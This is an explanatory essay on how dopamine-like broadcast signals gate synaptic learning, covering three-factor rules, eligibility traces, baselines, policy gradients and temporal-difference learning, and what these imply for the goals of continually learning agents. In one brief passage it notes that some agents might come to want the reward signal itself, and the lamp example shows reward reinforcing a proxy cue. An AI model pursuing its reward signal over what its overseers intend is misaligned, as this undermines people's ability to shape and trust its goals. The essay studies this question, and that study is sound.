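# Neuromodulatory gating as a model of how reward signals shape goals in agents that keep learning

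## The question and the concepts behind it

In neuromodulatory gating, a few chemicals, such as dopamine, control learning in a brain. Small groups of neurons release these chemicals over wide areas, which helps determine which recent activity leaves a lasting change. This gating is also a candidate model of how an animal or machine that keeps learning from a reward signal acquires its goals.

A rat in a cage presses a lever, and two seconds later a food pellet drops into a tray. Neurons in the rat's midbrain fire a short burst and release dopamine into the striatum, a large structure that helps to select actions. This pulse of dopamine reaches a vast number of synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects the next. For the rat to press more often in future, some of these synapses must change, and nearly all the others should stay as they are. The difficulty is determining which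 ones should change, because much the same pulse reaches all of them, two seconds after the press. By then the rat has also walked to the tray and sniffed it, and each of those acts had active neurons of its own.

Matsuda, Furuta and colleagues (2009), in *Single Nigrostriatal Dopaminergic Neurons Form Widely Spread and Highly Dense Axonal Arborizations*, measured how far a single dopamine neuron reaches. They infected rat neurons with a virus carrying the gene for a fluorescent protein and traced eight dopamine neurons in full. Inside the striatum, one neuron's branches had an average total length of about 47 centimetres and spread through 2.7% of the structure's volume. At average density, that volume holds about 75,000 neurons, each with thousands of synapses. About 37 dopamine neurons firing together could cover the whole striatum on one side of the brain.

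Plasticity is the capacity of a synapse to grow stronger or weaker with experience. In the classical account, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse strengthens when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another. This joint activity identifies which synapses were involved in an action, but not whether the action was worth taking. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) illustrates the problem with a T-shaped maze. When an animal turns left at the junction, neurons that represent the place and neurons that represent the turn are active together, so by Hebb's principle the synapses between them strengthen whether or not there is cheese at the end of the left arm.

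A neuromodulator can supply that information. Neuromodulators (here mainly dopamine, acetylcholine, serotonin and noradrenaline) are chemicals that change how many neurons respond and learn. Theorists describe their role in learning with a three-factor rule, in which a connection between neurons, or synapse, changes according to the activity before it, the activity after it and a broadcast signal. This signal is a single number, or nearly so, sent to many synapses at once. Joint activity alone leaves an eligibility trace, a fading mark at the synapse. If the broadcast signal arrives before the trace has faded, the synapse changes. In the simplest version of the rule, the change equals the trace multiplied by the signal.

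Dopamine can reach every synapse in the rat's striatum but change few of them, because most are unmarked when it arrives. The synapses that drove the scratch are also marked, so one trial cannot separate them from the synapses that drove the press. Repeated trials can, because the press comes before every pellet and the scratch comes before only a few.

### Gates and teaching signals

A broadcast signal could act as a gate or as a teaching signal. A gate controls whether, or how much, a connection can change, while the connection's own recent activity determines the direction. A teaching signal's sign and size determine the direction and amount of the change. In the formal treatment by Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018), a signal of zero leaves a marked synapse unchanged, and a negative signal weakens a synapse that a positive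 one would have strengthened.

What an animal comes to want depends a good deal on whether dopamine only gates learning or also distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. If dopamine were purely a gate, and opened equally for a sugar pellet and a burnt paw, a rat would store both memories well, but dopamine would give it no preference between them. Something else would have to supply the preference, whereas a dopamine signal that rises for sugar and dips for the burn supplies it directly.

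Gating and teaching signals are harder to tell apart in the laboratory than their definitions suggest. In slices of rodent striatum, blocking certain dopamine receptors eliminates ordinary plasticity, which looks like gating. But as Frémaux and Gerstner note, those experiments compared only two conditions, blocked receptors and a low background level of dopamine. They cannot show whether more dopamine would have caused more change, or whether a dip below the background level would have reversed it. The same chemical may also act as a gate at one type of synapse and a teaching signal at another.

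Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, does neither job. It computes a separate error for each unit from the errors in the next layer. Gerstner and colleagues classify it separately because a signal tailored to each neuron is no longer a broadcast, and a brain would need finely tuned feedback wiring to deliver such a signal.

### Reward, value and goals

For an animal, reward is an outcome, such as food, that strengthens the behaviour leading to it, while for an artificial agent it is a number that a program computes. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents on reward, also uses a value function, the agent's learned estimate of the future reward that follows from a situation or plan. The agent improves this estimate using the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus newly expected future reward, minus what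 the agent had expected.

If one pellet counts as 1, the first pellet produces an error of 1 in an untrained rat, which expects nothing, and the value of pressing goes up. Once the rat fully expects the pellet, getting it produces an error of 0, and the rat learns nothing more. If the feeder then jams, the error is −1. This kind of error is a teaching signal that tracks surprise about reward, so a rat that eats well every day may get very little of it.

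A goal is an outcome whose representation steers the agent's choices, so that behaviour changes when the outcome's worth changes or when the means to it change. A simple test is to take a rat trained to press a lever for pellets, let it eat pellets until it is full, and then give it the lever. If it was pressing to get pellets, it should now press less. If it presses as before, reward has built a habit, and the pellets that trained the pressing are not its goal.

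Goals can also differ from rewards in more complex ways. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that generates reward signals. Evolution built in rewards for food, warmth, play and company, because a reward for reproductive success would come far too late to guide a young animal. But people also acquire goals that no gene could specify. The essay gives the example of the shame people feel when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. The steering subsystem has no representation of "scientist" or "admiration", yet the shame is real and changes their behaviour.

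Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem come to predict the innate reactions, and in doing so attach learned concepts to them. He acknowledges that the details of the theory are far from validated. The gap between reward and goal exists under any theory, because the reward comes from one part of the system and the content of the goal from another, and only the second part has the concepts. Researchers disagree about whether some agents close the gap in another way, by coming to want the reward signal itself.

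### Staying able to learn without losing what is there

The rat in the cage is a continual learner, an agent whose lasting state keeps changing through experience while it is in use. Such an agent faces the problem of stability and plasticity. If every experience can alter its connections, new learning overwrites old, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Connections that become too rigid protect old knowledge but stop the agent from learning.

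Hebb's principle alone leads to overwriting, because any coincidence of activity can change synapses. Frémaux and Gerstner describe how a gate would help, using the example of a network that recognises apples and is shown a banana for the first time. The failure to recognise the banana triggers a novelty signal, which lets the synapses among the active neurons strengthen. The "apple" synapses receive the same signal but don't change, because their neurons are silent. Familiar apples trigger no novelty signal, so they cause no further change.

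The apple memory survives because bananas happen to activate other neurons. If the network were shown a pear, which might activate half of the apple neurons, the same gate would open on connections that the old memory depends on. A gate therefore reduces how often existing knowledge is exposed to change, but it cannot protect knowledge that shares connections with something new and important.

Some of the selection happens later, during consolidation, the process that makes a recent change persist. At synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region central to forming memories, a weakly induced change fades within an hour or two unless it is consolidated, so the brain has that long to select which changes to keep.

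Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the engineering problem can be solved. According to the overview of a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm named continual backprop. He also co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning, so he is not a neutral judge. Learned goals face the same problem as any other learned content. If an agent is too plastic, recent rewards could overwrite a good goal, and if it is too stable, a bad goal would be hard to remove.

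### Weights and notes

In an artificial network, numbers called weights take the place of synaptic strengths. An artificial agent can learn without changing its weights. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish updates to a model's weights from changes to the scaffold around it, which includes its prompts, stored memories and tools. They describe weight updates as the slower and more stable route to lasting improvement, and scaffold changes as usually faster and easier to undo.

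In 2026, agents usually store notes around a model whose weights stay fixed. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a company blog post, calls text memory the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched "dreaming", which its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and curates its stored memories. Anthropic's concept of agent memory does not involve the weights of the underlying model, Claude, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's research. Developers do update weights, but mostly in training runs they schedule themselves. The two methods can also be combined. Engram gave models a fixed set of notes and trained the weights by reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across its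 benchmarks.

In *What is agent memory?*, Downes (2026) sees a stark contrast between agents and people, because in a human "the model is the memory" and its training never turns off. By the definition above, an agent with notes still counts as a continual learner, since its notes last and keep changing. How well does the neuromodulatory model fit such an agent?

The problem of selection carries over almost unchanged to agents that keep notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Keeping more does not solve this, since in one experiment, according to the headline of the 机器之心 article, an agent that wrote 413 notes lost to one that wrote nine. The blindness of the signal does not carry over. A note is text about a subject, and a person can read, dispute and delete it, whereas a change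 in synapses or weights has no such label. The model therefore applies directly to agents whose weights change, and only by analogy to agents with notes.

### Three claims to test

Put in a form that evidence could contradict, the model comes to three claims.

The first claim is that the broadcast signal determines which synaptic changes last. If two sets of synapses go through the same activity and the signal follows only one of them, only that one should show a lasting change. Evidence against the claim would include an equally lasting change without the signal, or a finding that the signal affects only an animal's behavior at the moment. The second is plausible because neuromodulators alter how readily neurons fire as well as how they learn. A rat on a dopamine-blocking drug may stop pressing a lever because it has learned nothing or because it has become sluggish.

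The second claim is that only recently active representations can be selected, where a representation is the pattern of activity that stands for a place, an action or an idea. Testing this claim requires specifying how recent the activity must be. Eligibility traces in models of reward learning typically last a few hundred milliseconds, too short for the rat and its lever, while the comparable marks that precede consolidation last about an hour. If the claim allows either window, it fits almost any result. "Active" also needs a precise definition. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* presents a model of hippocampal learning in which the trace depends on the input neuron alone, so the receiving neuron doesn't need to fire. The brain also replays old experiences during sleep and quiet rest, which makes their representations active again. A representation can therefore be recently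 active even if the event itself happened hours ago.

Third, the signal does not carry information about what caused it. The same pulse could follow a lever press, a left turn or a well-sung note. This claim is the easiest of the three to challenge, because anatomy already qualifies it. According to the Asterisk essay, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind signals to different compartments of the fly's centre for associative learning. In the rat, a single dopamine neuron covers only a few per cent of the striatum, so different neurons could in principle deliver different messages to different places. Gerstner and colleagues also caution that no neuromodulator reaches every synapse. But even several hundred signals would be very few compared with the number of synapses that receive them, so the claim still holds as a matter of degree. It would fail if the signals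 were specific enough to pick out individual actions or ideas.

If all three hold, whoever controls the reward controls when learning happens and perhaps its direction, but has much less control over what is learned. Suppose a lamp beside the lever lights up whenever a press delivers a pellet. The representations of the lamp and the press are both active when the dopamine arrives, so both get credit. Whether the rat ends up caring about the lever, the lamp or the pellet depends on what else its brain was representing at the time and on whether later trials present the three separately, rather than on anything in the dopamine pulse.

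## Theory: how one broadcast signal changes particular connections

A broadcast signal changes only the connections that carry an eligibility trace. Whether these are the right ones depends on how the trace forms and on the signal's average over many trials.

### From Hebb's rule to three factors

The simplest form of Hebb's rule multiplies two activities:

Δw = η × pre × post

Here w is the strength, or weight, of a connection, and Δw is the change in that weight. "Pre" and "post" are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. If either neuron is silent, the product is zero and the weight doesn't change.

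A finer version depends on the order in which neurons fire their brief electrical pulses, or spikes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a connection typically strengthens if the sender fires a few milliseconds before the receiver and weakens if it fires just after. Either way, the weight changes at once, before the animal can know the outcome.

A three-factor rule delays the change. It first stores the Hebbian product in the trace, e, which then decays. If a burst of joint activity sets e to 1, then after t seconds

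e = exp(−t/τ)

where τ is the decay time, after which about 37% of the trace is left. The weight changes only when the broadcast signal, M, arrives:

Δw = η × M × e

Multiplying M by e is a modeling choice. Frémaux and Gerstner point out that there are too few experiments to determine how the three factors combine, and that in some tissue dopamine changes the shape of the timing rule as well as its strength. Most of the theory uses the product, which is the simplest form that works.

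In *Solving the distal reward problem through linkage of STDP and dopamine signaling* (2007), the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich used a rule of this kind to ask how dopamine released almost everywhere could "influence the right synapses at the right time". In his model, the trace sums the changes that STDP would make, positive or negative, and decays with a time constant of one second. The weight changes at a rate equal to the trace times the dopamine concentration.

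Izhikevich's patent of the same title (2012) describes the simulated network, which had 1,000 neurons and about 100,000 connections. Each neuron fired roughly once a second. He picked one connection at random and set its weight to zero. Whenever the receiving neuron happened to fire within 10 milliseconds after the sending neuron, which occurred every few minutes, he released dopamine to the whole network one to three seconds later. In 42 of 50 runs, the chosen connection reached its maximum weight within a simulated hour, after about 40 rewards.

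All the neurons kept firing during the delay before the dopamine arrived, but this did little to disturb the trace. Two neurons that each fire once a second come within 50 milliseconds of each other only about once in 20 seconds, so chance pairings seldom overwrote it. Many other pairs fired together by chance just before a reward, and their connections changed too. But which neuron fired first was random, so over many rewards the increases and decreases cancelled. Izhikevich also made the weakening side of STDP 50% larger than the strengthening side, so unrelated connections gradually weakened.

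The same network could learn a simple behaviour. Izhikevich stimulated one group of 50 neurons and compared the number of spikes in two other groups, which stood for two movements. When he rewarded the first movement, its share of trials rose from about half to nearly 80% in fewer than 100 trials. After 400 trials he rewarded the second movement instead, and the network switched to it in fewer than 50 trials.

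These results depend on sparse, precisely timed firing. If neurons signalled by firing faster, their spikes would coincide in both orders, and the rule's larger weakening effect would outweigh its strengthening effect. Izhikevich therefore expected his rule to fail for such signals. He also acknowledged that there was then no direct evidence that dopamine acts on STDP in this way.

In any version of the rule, a delayed signal has less effect. Mikaitis, Pineda García and colleagues (2018), in *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System*, ran Izhikevich's equations on a computer designed to simulate spiking neurons. They paired two spikes once and released dopamine after delays of between 4 milliseconds and 3 seconds. The weight changed less as the delay grew, and after about 2.4 seconds it did not change at all. Experiments are needed to determine how long the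 marks last at real synapses.

### A cause and a bystander

Because traces fade, the rule favours whatever happened last. Suppose the rat presses its lever, scratches itself a second and a half later, and gets a pellet half a second after that. Only the press caused the pellet. The learning rate is 0.1, τ is one second, M is 1, and each act sets the trace of its own connection to 1.

The connection behind the press was active 2 seconds before the reward. Its trace has decayed to exp(−2), or 0.135, so it gains 0.1 × 1 × 0.135, which is about 0.014. The connection behind the scratch was active only 0.5 seconds before the reward, so its trace is exp(−0.5), or 0.607, and it gains about 0.061. After one trial, the scratch has received about four and a half times as much credit as the press.

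A longer τ would narrow the gap, since at 10 seconds the two traces would be 0.82 and 0.95. But the press would still have the smaller trace, and a long trace also marks everything else the rat did in the meantime.

Two kinds of later experience can correct the error. In the first, the rat presses without scratching and gets its pellet. Each such trial adds about 0.014 to the press and nothing to the scratch, so the press overtakes the scratch after four such trials. In the second, the rat scratches without pressing and gets no pellet. If M is the reward, it is zero and the scratch keeps its 0.061. If M is the reward minus what the rat expected, and the rat fully expected a pellet, M is −1 and the scratch loses the whole 0.061.

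If the rat scratches after every press and at no other time, it gets neither kind of experience. The scratch then keeps gaining four and a half times as fast as the press, whatever the learning rate.

### Why the signal's average matters

Over many trials, a connection's average change is the learning rate times the average of M × e. That average splits into two parts with quite different effects. Write each quantity as its mean plus a deviation from the mean:

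M = mean M + (M − mean M)

e = mean e + (e − mean e)

Multiplying these gives four terms. Two of them contain a single deviation multiplied by a constant, and since deviations average to zero, both terms vanish. What remains is

average Δw = η × [Cov(M, e) + mean M × mean e]

The covariance, Cov(M, e), is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive when the signal tends to be high on the trials where the trace is high, so it measures whether activity at this connection is correlated with reward. The second term contains no information about that correlation, because randomly shuffling the rewards among the trials would not change it.

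Suppose the rat now presses on half of all trials and scratches on half, independently, with the same timing as before. Every press earns a pellet and nothing else does. If M is the reward itself, its mean is 0.5. The scratch's trace is 0.607 on half the trials, so its mean is about 0.30. The scratch's trace has zero covariance with reward, but the second term, the product of the two means, is 0.5 × 0.30, so the scratch still gains about 0.015 per trial. The press has a positive covariance but a much weaker trace, and gains only about 0.007. More experience therefore widens the gap in the scratch's favor.

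A signal with a positive average therefore strengthens whatever is often active. It can easily strengthen a common but useless action more than a rare but effective one, because the common action leaves a stronger trace. A signal with a negative average weakens whatever is often active, including actions that work.

Subtracting a baseline equal to the average reward fixes this. M then becomes +0.5 on rewarded trials and −0.5 on unrewarded ones. The scratch gains 0.03 on half of the trials where it occurs and loses 0.03 on the other half, so its average change is zero. The press gains about 0.0034 per trial, which is slower than before, but now only the press trends steadily upward.

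That trend takes time to show. After 100 trials, the press has gained about 0.34, while chance has typically moved the scratch up or down by 0.21. If the rat had many unrelated habits like scratching, about 6 in 100 would still rank above the press. After 1,000 trials, fewer than one in a million would. Frémaux and Gerstner report that rules based on covariance typically need thousands of trials.

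In *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010) derived this split for a broad class of learning rules and tested how large an average signal the rules could tolerate. They gave five simulated neurons the same 50 inputs and required each to reproduce a one-second target series of spikes. After each trial, every connection received the same signal, based on the group's average score minus a running average of past scores. The researchers then added a constant to the signal so that it no longer averaged zero.

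With no offset, reward-modulated STDP learned the task. An offset of about a quarter of the signal's standard deviation was enough to prevent learning, and a negative offset of 0.4 standard deviations left the neurons performing worse than before training. Slower learning over 80,000 trials made little difference, so the failure did not come from noise. The neurons' errors also suggested that the second term was responsible. Their first spikes came too early with a positive offset, as happens under STDP without any reward, and too late with a negative one.

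Even an accurate overall average, used as the baseline, may leave the signal biased on individual tasks. Suppose an animal faces two tasks in random order and currently scores 0.4 on the first and 0.6 on the second. The overall baseline is 0.5, so the signal averages −0.1 on the first task and +0.1 on the second. These opposite biases can widen the gap that produced them. In one simulation by Frémaux and colleagues, performance on two tasks improved for about 4,000 trials while the scores happened to stay close. Then a small difference appeared, and performance returned to its starting level and stayed there.

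Keeping a separate baseline for each task solved the problem. A component that predicts the reward for each task is called a critic, and with one the network learned at least 32 tasks at once. Training on one task at a time, in blocks of 500 trials, also worked, because a running average then has time to settle. But reward-modulated STDP cannot train the critic, since it needs an accurate critic before it can learn anything. Frémaux and colleagues consider this a strong objection to the rule as an account of the brain, unless some other form of learning trains the critic.

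A carefully arranged bias can also be useful. As Frémaux and Gerstner point out, Izhikevich's rewards were always positive, so his signal had a positive average. But he had balanced STDP so that the average trace was slightly negative. The product of the two averages was therefore negative, which pushed all the weights gently down, while the covariance raised the one connection that was rewarded. This works when the task is to pick out one connection and suppress the rest, but it is not a general method for increasing reward.

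### The kinship with policy gradients

Another way to remove the bias is to build a trace whose average is zero, so that the second term vanishes whatever the average of M. Deriving how each weight should change to increase average reward produces such a trace. In machine learning, a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and policy-gradient methods adjust it in the direction of higher average reward. Ronald Williams published the classic version for neural networks in 1992.

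Take a single neuron that fires at random with probability p, where p rises with its weighted input. In the standard logistic model of such a neuron, the trace is

e = (y − p) × x

where x is the input, and y is 1 if the neuron fired and 0 if it did not. The trace records how far the neuron departed from its own expected behaviour. Suppose x is 1 and p is 0.2. On the 20% of occasions when the neuron fires, the trace is +0.8, and on the other 80% it is −0.2. These average to zero.

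Suppose the reward is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 when it stays silent. The average of M × e is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the weight rises and the neuron fires more often. This average equals the slope of average reward with respect to the weight. If the reward is 1 whether or not the neuron fires, the average is 0.16 − 0.16 = 0, and the weight doesn't change on average. Hebb's rule multiplied by the same constant reward would strengthen the connection indefinitely.

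The result extends to a whole network. If each neuron keeps a trace of its own random departures and every connection receives the same reward signal, then on average the weights move in the direction that most steeply increases reward. No neuron needs information about the others' activity. *Reinforcement learning through modulation of spike-timing-dependent synaptic plasticity* (2007) derived such rules by applying a reinforcement-learning algorithm to randomly spiking neurons, and found that the rules resembled forms of plasticity observed in experiments.

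In the simulations by Frémaux and colleagues, a rule derived in this way tolerated offsets that ruined reward-modulated STDP. A baseline still helped this kind of rule by reducing noise, whereas reward-modulated STDP cannot learn properly without one. If reward is always 1, the neuron's weight in the example has no average trend, but it still jumps by 0.8 or −0.2 times the learning rate on each trial. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward removes these jumps.

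The derivation also requires randomness, since a neuron that always does the same thing has no variations in its behavior to reinforce. Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008), in *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, similarly found that reward-modulated STDP needs spontaneous firing and variation from trial to trial. They suggested that supplying this variation may be a function of the apparent unreliability of neurons in the cortex. This requirement matters for an agent's eventual goals because reward can strengthen only what the agent already does at least occasionally.

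A learning rule with a mathematical guarantee about its average behavior can still fail in practice. Vasilaki, Frémaux and colleagues (2009), in *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space*, simulated a rat searching for a hidden platform in a pool. Cells representing the rat's position drove a ring of cells representing directions of movement. Connections within the ring forced its activity into a single bump, whose location set the rat's course. The standard policy-gradient rule failed in this network. When some Hebbian bias was restored to the rule, the network learned the task within 20 trials, about as fast as real rats.

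Vasilaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the bump of activity. The rat's direction of movement depended on the activity of the whole ring, so small fluctuations in a single neuron's activity no longer corresponded closely to what the rat did. The derived rule is therefore the better starting point where individual neurons influence behaviour directly, and a bias may help where they act only as a group.

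### How cues acquire value

All the rules so far wait for the reward itself, and with a τ of one second a press 10 seconds before the pellet would have a trace of only 0.00005. Temporal-difference learning deals with longer delays by letting the agent learn from changes in its own predictions. Let V be the agent's value function. When the agent moves from one situation to the next, the temporal-difference error is

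δ = reward + V(next situation) − V(previous situation)

This is the reward prediction error, which the agent calculates at every step. Many versions shrink V(next situation) slightly, so that distant rewards count for less. The agent adds a fraction of δ to the value of the previous situation, and can use the same δ as the broadcast signal M for the connections that determine its actions.

Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times, a click follows it, and a pellet worth 1 follows the click. All values start at zero, and half of each error is added to the value of the preceding event. The errors at the three events then change as follows.

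| Trial | Error at tone | Error at click | Error at pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

On the first trial only the pellet is a surprise, and the click gains a value of 0.5 from it. On the second trial the click produces an error of 0.5, because it now has value and the tone had not led the rat to expect any. The tone then gains value from the click. With enough repetition nearly all the error moves to the tone, the one event that the rat cannot foresee. The total error on each trial stays at 1, apart from rounding, because learning moves the surprise earlier without adding to it.

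A positive error at the tone changes connections in the same way as a positive error at a pellet. If pressing a second lever turned on the tone, the resulting error would strengthen that press because its trace would still be fresh. The tone now has value for the rat, although the rat was not born liking it. A chain of such cues can connect an action to a reward minutes away, even if no trace lasts more than a few seconds.

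A learned value like V(tone) isn't yet a goal in the sense used here, because it changes only when there is a prediction error. If the rat has just eaten its fill, V(tone) stays high until the rat hears the tone again and gets a pellet that is now worth little to it. Until then, the rat would keep working for the tone, so it would fail the test of responding at once when an outcome loses its worth. To pass, the rat would need to represent what the tone leads to as well as how good the tone has been.

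Part of this pattern can emerge without anyone programming it. Izhikevich made a group of neurons in his network control dopamine release, and let the same rule modify their inputs. At first they responded to a stimulus that stood for the reward. After he repeatedly presented a cue about a second before that stimulus, they responded mainly to the cue, and when he added another cue before the first, the response moved to the new one. But the network showed no dip in dopamine when the reward failed to arrive, because it could not represent when the reward was due. Izhikevich therefore did not regard the signal as a true temporal-difference error. Researchers dispute whether dopamine in living animals carries such an error.

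Temporal-difference learning and the covariance rules use expectation in opposite ways. Reward-modulated STDP needs a signal that averages zero to learn properly, whereas temporal-difference learning is driven by errors that do not average zero and stops once they do. According to Frémaux and Gerstner, temporal-difference learning can also succeed after only a few trials, because a single error usually moves the weights the right way. But it needs neurons that already represent the agent's situation usefully, and the theory doesn't explain how such representations arise. If the rat's brain had no distinct activity for the tone, the rat could not learn the tone's value.

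### What one number leaves out

A policy-gradient rule with a broadcast signal gives the right update on average, but that average becomes harder to detect as more neurons affect the reward. Suppose N neurons each raise or lower the reward by one unit, independently and at random, and each neuron's trace is +1 or −1 to match. The product of the reward and one neuron's trace is the sum of that neuron's own contribution, which is always +1, and the contributions of the other N − 1 neurons, each +1 or −1 at random. These random contributions have a sum with a typical size of √(N − 1).

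With 101 neurons, the noise at each connection is 10 times the useful signal, and with 10,001 neurons it is 100 times. Averaging over trials divides the noise by the square root of the number of trials, so the noise shrinks to the size of the signal after about 100 trials in the smaller network and 10,000 in the larger one. Subtracting a baseline would not help, because the reward already averages zero.

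The difficulty of learning from a broadcast reward depends on how many neurons or connections affect the reward, which can be far fewer than the number that receive it. Legenstein and colleagues showed this with a model of an experiment in which monkeys earned food by changing the firing rate of a single neuron in their cortex, and learned to do so within minutes. The simulated network had 4,000 neurons, and one signal reached all 142,813 connections between its excitatory neurons, but only two chosen neurons controlled that signal. It rose whenever neuron A fired and fell whenever neuron B fired. A's firing rate went up and B's went down, and when the researchers swapped their roles after 10 simulated minutes, the rates reversed. The average rate of 20 other neurons did not change. An action that requires thousands of neurons to cooperate would be much harder to learn in this way.

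Gradient learning in artificial networks avoids most of this noise by calculating how each weight affects the output. In the example above, every neuron would directly receive the value of its own contribution, +1, so one trial would be enough. Backpropagation calculates these contributions by sending the output errors back through the same weights that carried the activity forward, as Kuśmierz, Isomura and Toyoizumi explain in *Learning with three factors* (2017).

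Engineers who train artificial networks on reward usually combine the two methods. The network chooses an action, and backpropagation calculates for every weight how a small change in it would alter the probability of that action. The algorithm then multiplies this whole set of numbers by one scalar, such as the reward minus a baseline:

Δw = η × M × (slope of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to w)

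The equation has the same form as the three-factor rule, with a calculated slope in place of the local trace. But randomness now enters only through the choice of action, so a network with a million weights doesn't have a million separate sources of noise. A scalar temporal-difference error can train a value network in the same way, and Kuśmierz and colleagues credit this approach with human-level or superhuman play in backgammon, Atari games and Go.

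Several learning rules are compromises between a pure broadcast and full backpropagation. Kuśmierz and colleagues describe one in which feedback from the neurons that chose an action restricts plasticity to the connections involved in the choice, so a broadcast error changes only those connections. In another, the majority of a population of neurons determines a decision, and when that decision leads to punishment, the neurons in the minority receive a reward signal instead. *Three-Factor Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Mazurek, Caputa and colleagues, 2025) reviews e-prop, which approximates backpropagation through time, the version engineers use for networks whose activity unfolds over many steps. E-prop performs nearly as well as backpropagation through time on tasks such as speech recognition and word prediction. The review still lists scaling to large networks and real-world data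 among the open problems.

More detailed errors solve the problem of credit inside the network by specifying how to change each weight to make the chosen action more likely. But the scalar reward is still the only signal that the action was good, and it carries no information about why. A reward of 1 after a long series of actions does not show which of them mattered. It also does not distinguish the pellet from a lamp that always lights up with it, so backpropagation will strengthen any internal pathway that led to the action, including one that responds only to the lamp.

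## Experiments on synapses and on memory consolidation

Synapses hold marks of recent activity, and a neuromodulator arriving later can turn those marks into lasting changes. The marks last about a second in the striatum, several seconds in the cortex and about an hour in experiments on memory consolidation. These experiments also complicate the three-factor rule, because some marks may form without the two connected neurons being active together, and an unrelated event can supply the broadcast signal.

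According to Gerstner and colleagues, the theory predicts 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds for learning simple actions, roughly the length of one action. Until the mid-2010s, there were hardly any measurements to test this prediction.

### How long a synapse stays marked

In the striatum, the fibres that carry ordinary signals and those that release dopamine lie intermingled, so an electrical pulse excites both. *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014) reports how researchers in Tokyo used light to separate the two. Yagishita's (栁下) doctoral thesis of the same title describes the method in full. The method relies on spines, tiny bulges on a neuron's branches that each receive a synapse and grow as the synapse strengthens.

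Yagishita studied slices of mouse nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. A laser released the transmitter glutamate at a single spine, and 10 milliseconds later an electrode made the neuron fire three spikes. This pairing occurred ten times in one second. Blue light then triggered a burst of dopamine from fibres that carried a light-sensitive protein. After 15 rounds of this sequence, Yagishita tracked the spine's volume for 50 minutes.

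Spines grew most when the dopamine began 0.6 seconds after the start of the pairings. Dopamine that came a second before the pairings, or five seconds after they began, had no significant effect. The published paper gives the effective window as 0.3 to 2 seconds, but in the thesis growth differed significantly from growth without dopamine only at 0.6 and 1 second. Since the pairings lasted a second, dopamine at those delays arrived during the last few pairings or just as they ended. Gerstner and colleagues, who count from the end of the pairings, report that some growth was still visible at a delay of one second. The evidence that a trace outlasts the activity by a second is weaker than the published window suggests.

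The chemistry explains how a widespread signal can change one spine. In the thin outer branches of these neurons, dopamine causes one enzyme to make a messenger molecule, cAMP, which another enzyme quickly breaks down. Recent spikes let in calcium, which primes the first enzyme, so cAMP builds up in the branch only if dopamine follows the spikes closely. It then activates protein kinase A in both stimulated spines and their neighbours. Protein kinase A reduces the inhibition of another enzyme, CaMKII, which became strongly active only in the spine that had received glutamate, and only that spine grew.

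Traces in the cortex last longer. In *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, He, Huertas and colleagues (2015) stimulated two separate inputs to the same neuron in slices of mouse visual cortex. One input fired 10 milliseconds before a burst of spikes in the receiving neuron, and the other fired 10 milliseconds after it. Two hundred repetitions changed neither input. Puffing noradrenaline onto the slice afterward strengthened the first input, and puffing serotonin weakened the second. Delaying the noradrenaline by 5 seconds roughly halved the strengthening, and delaying it by 10 seconds abolished it. The trace for weakening was gone by 5 seconds.

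In the hippocampus, dopamine can strengthen a synapse even when it arrives up to a minute after the neurons fire. In *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine* (2015), Brzosko made the receiving neuron fire 20 milliseconds before its input, 100 times over about eight minutes. This normally weakened the synapse to about 60% of its original strength. Adding dopamine to the bath within a minute of the last pairing instead strengthened the synapse to 169%. Dopamine added after 10 minutes only cancelled the weakening, and after 30 minutes it had no effect.

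Unlike the trace in the theory, this mark needed fresh activity at the synapse as well as dopamine. Dopamine failed to convert it when Brzosko kept the input silent until the drug had washed out. Brzosko suggests that replay in the hippocampus, which becomes more frequent after a reward, could provide that activity in a living animal. The dopamine also stayed in the bath for at least 10 minutes, much longer than the brief pulse that follows a food pellet. Gerstner and colleagues think the process may have more to do with consolidation than with learning an action.

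### What sets the direction of change

The cortex uses different chemicals to gate the strengthening and weakening of synapses, whereas the simplest three-factor rule uses one signal for both. The order of firing determines which kind of trace a synapse carries, and each chemical acts on only one kind. Noradrenaline affected only the input that fired early, and serotonin affected only the one that fired late. These pairings also vary by region, since dopamine strengthened early-firing inputs in prefrontal cortex but had no effect in visual cortex.

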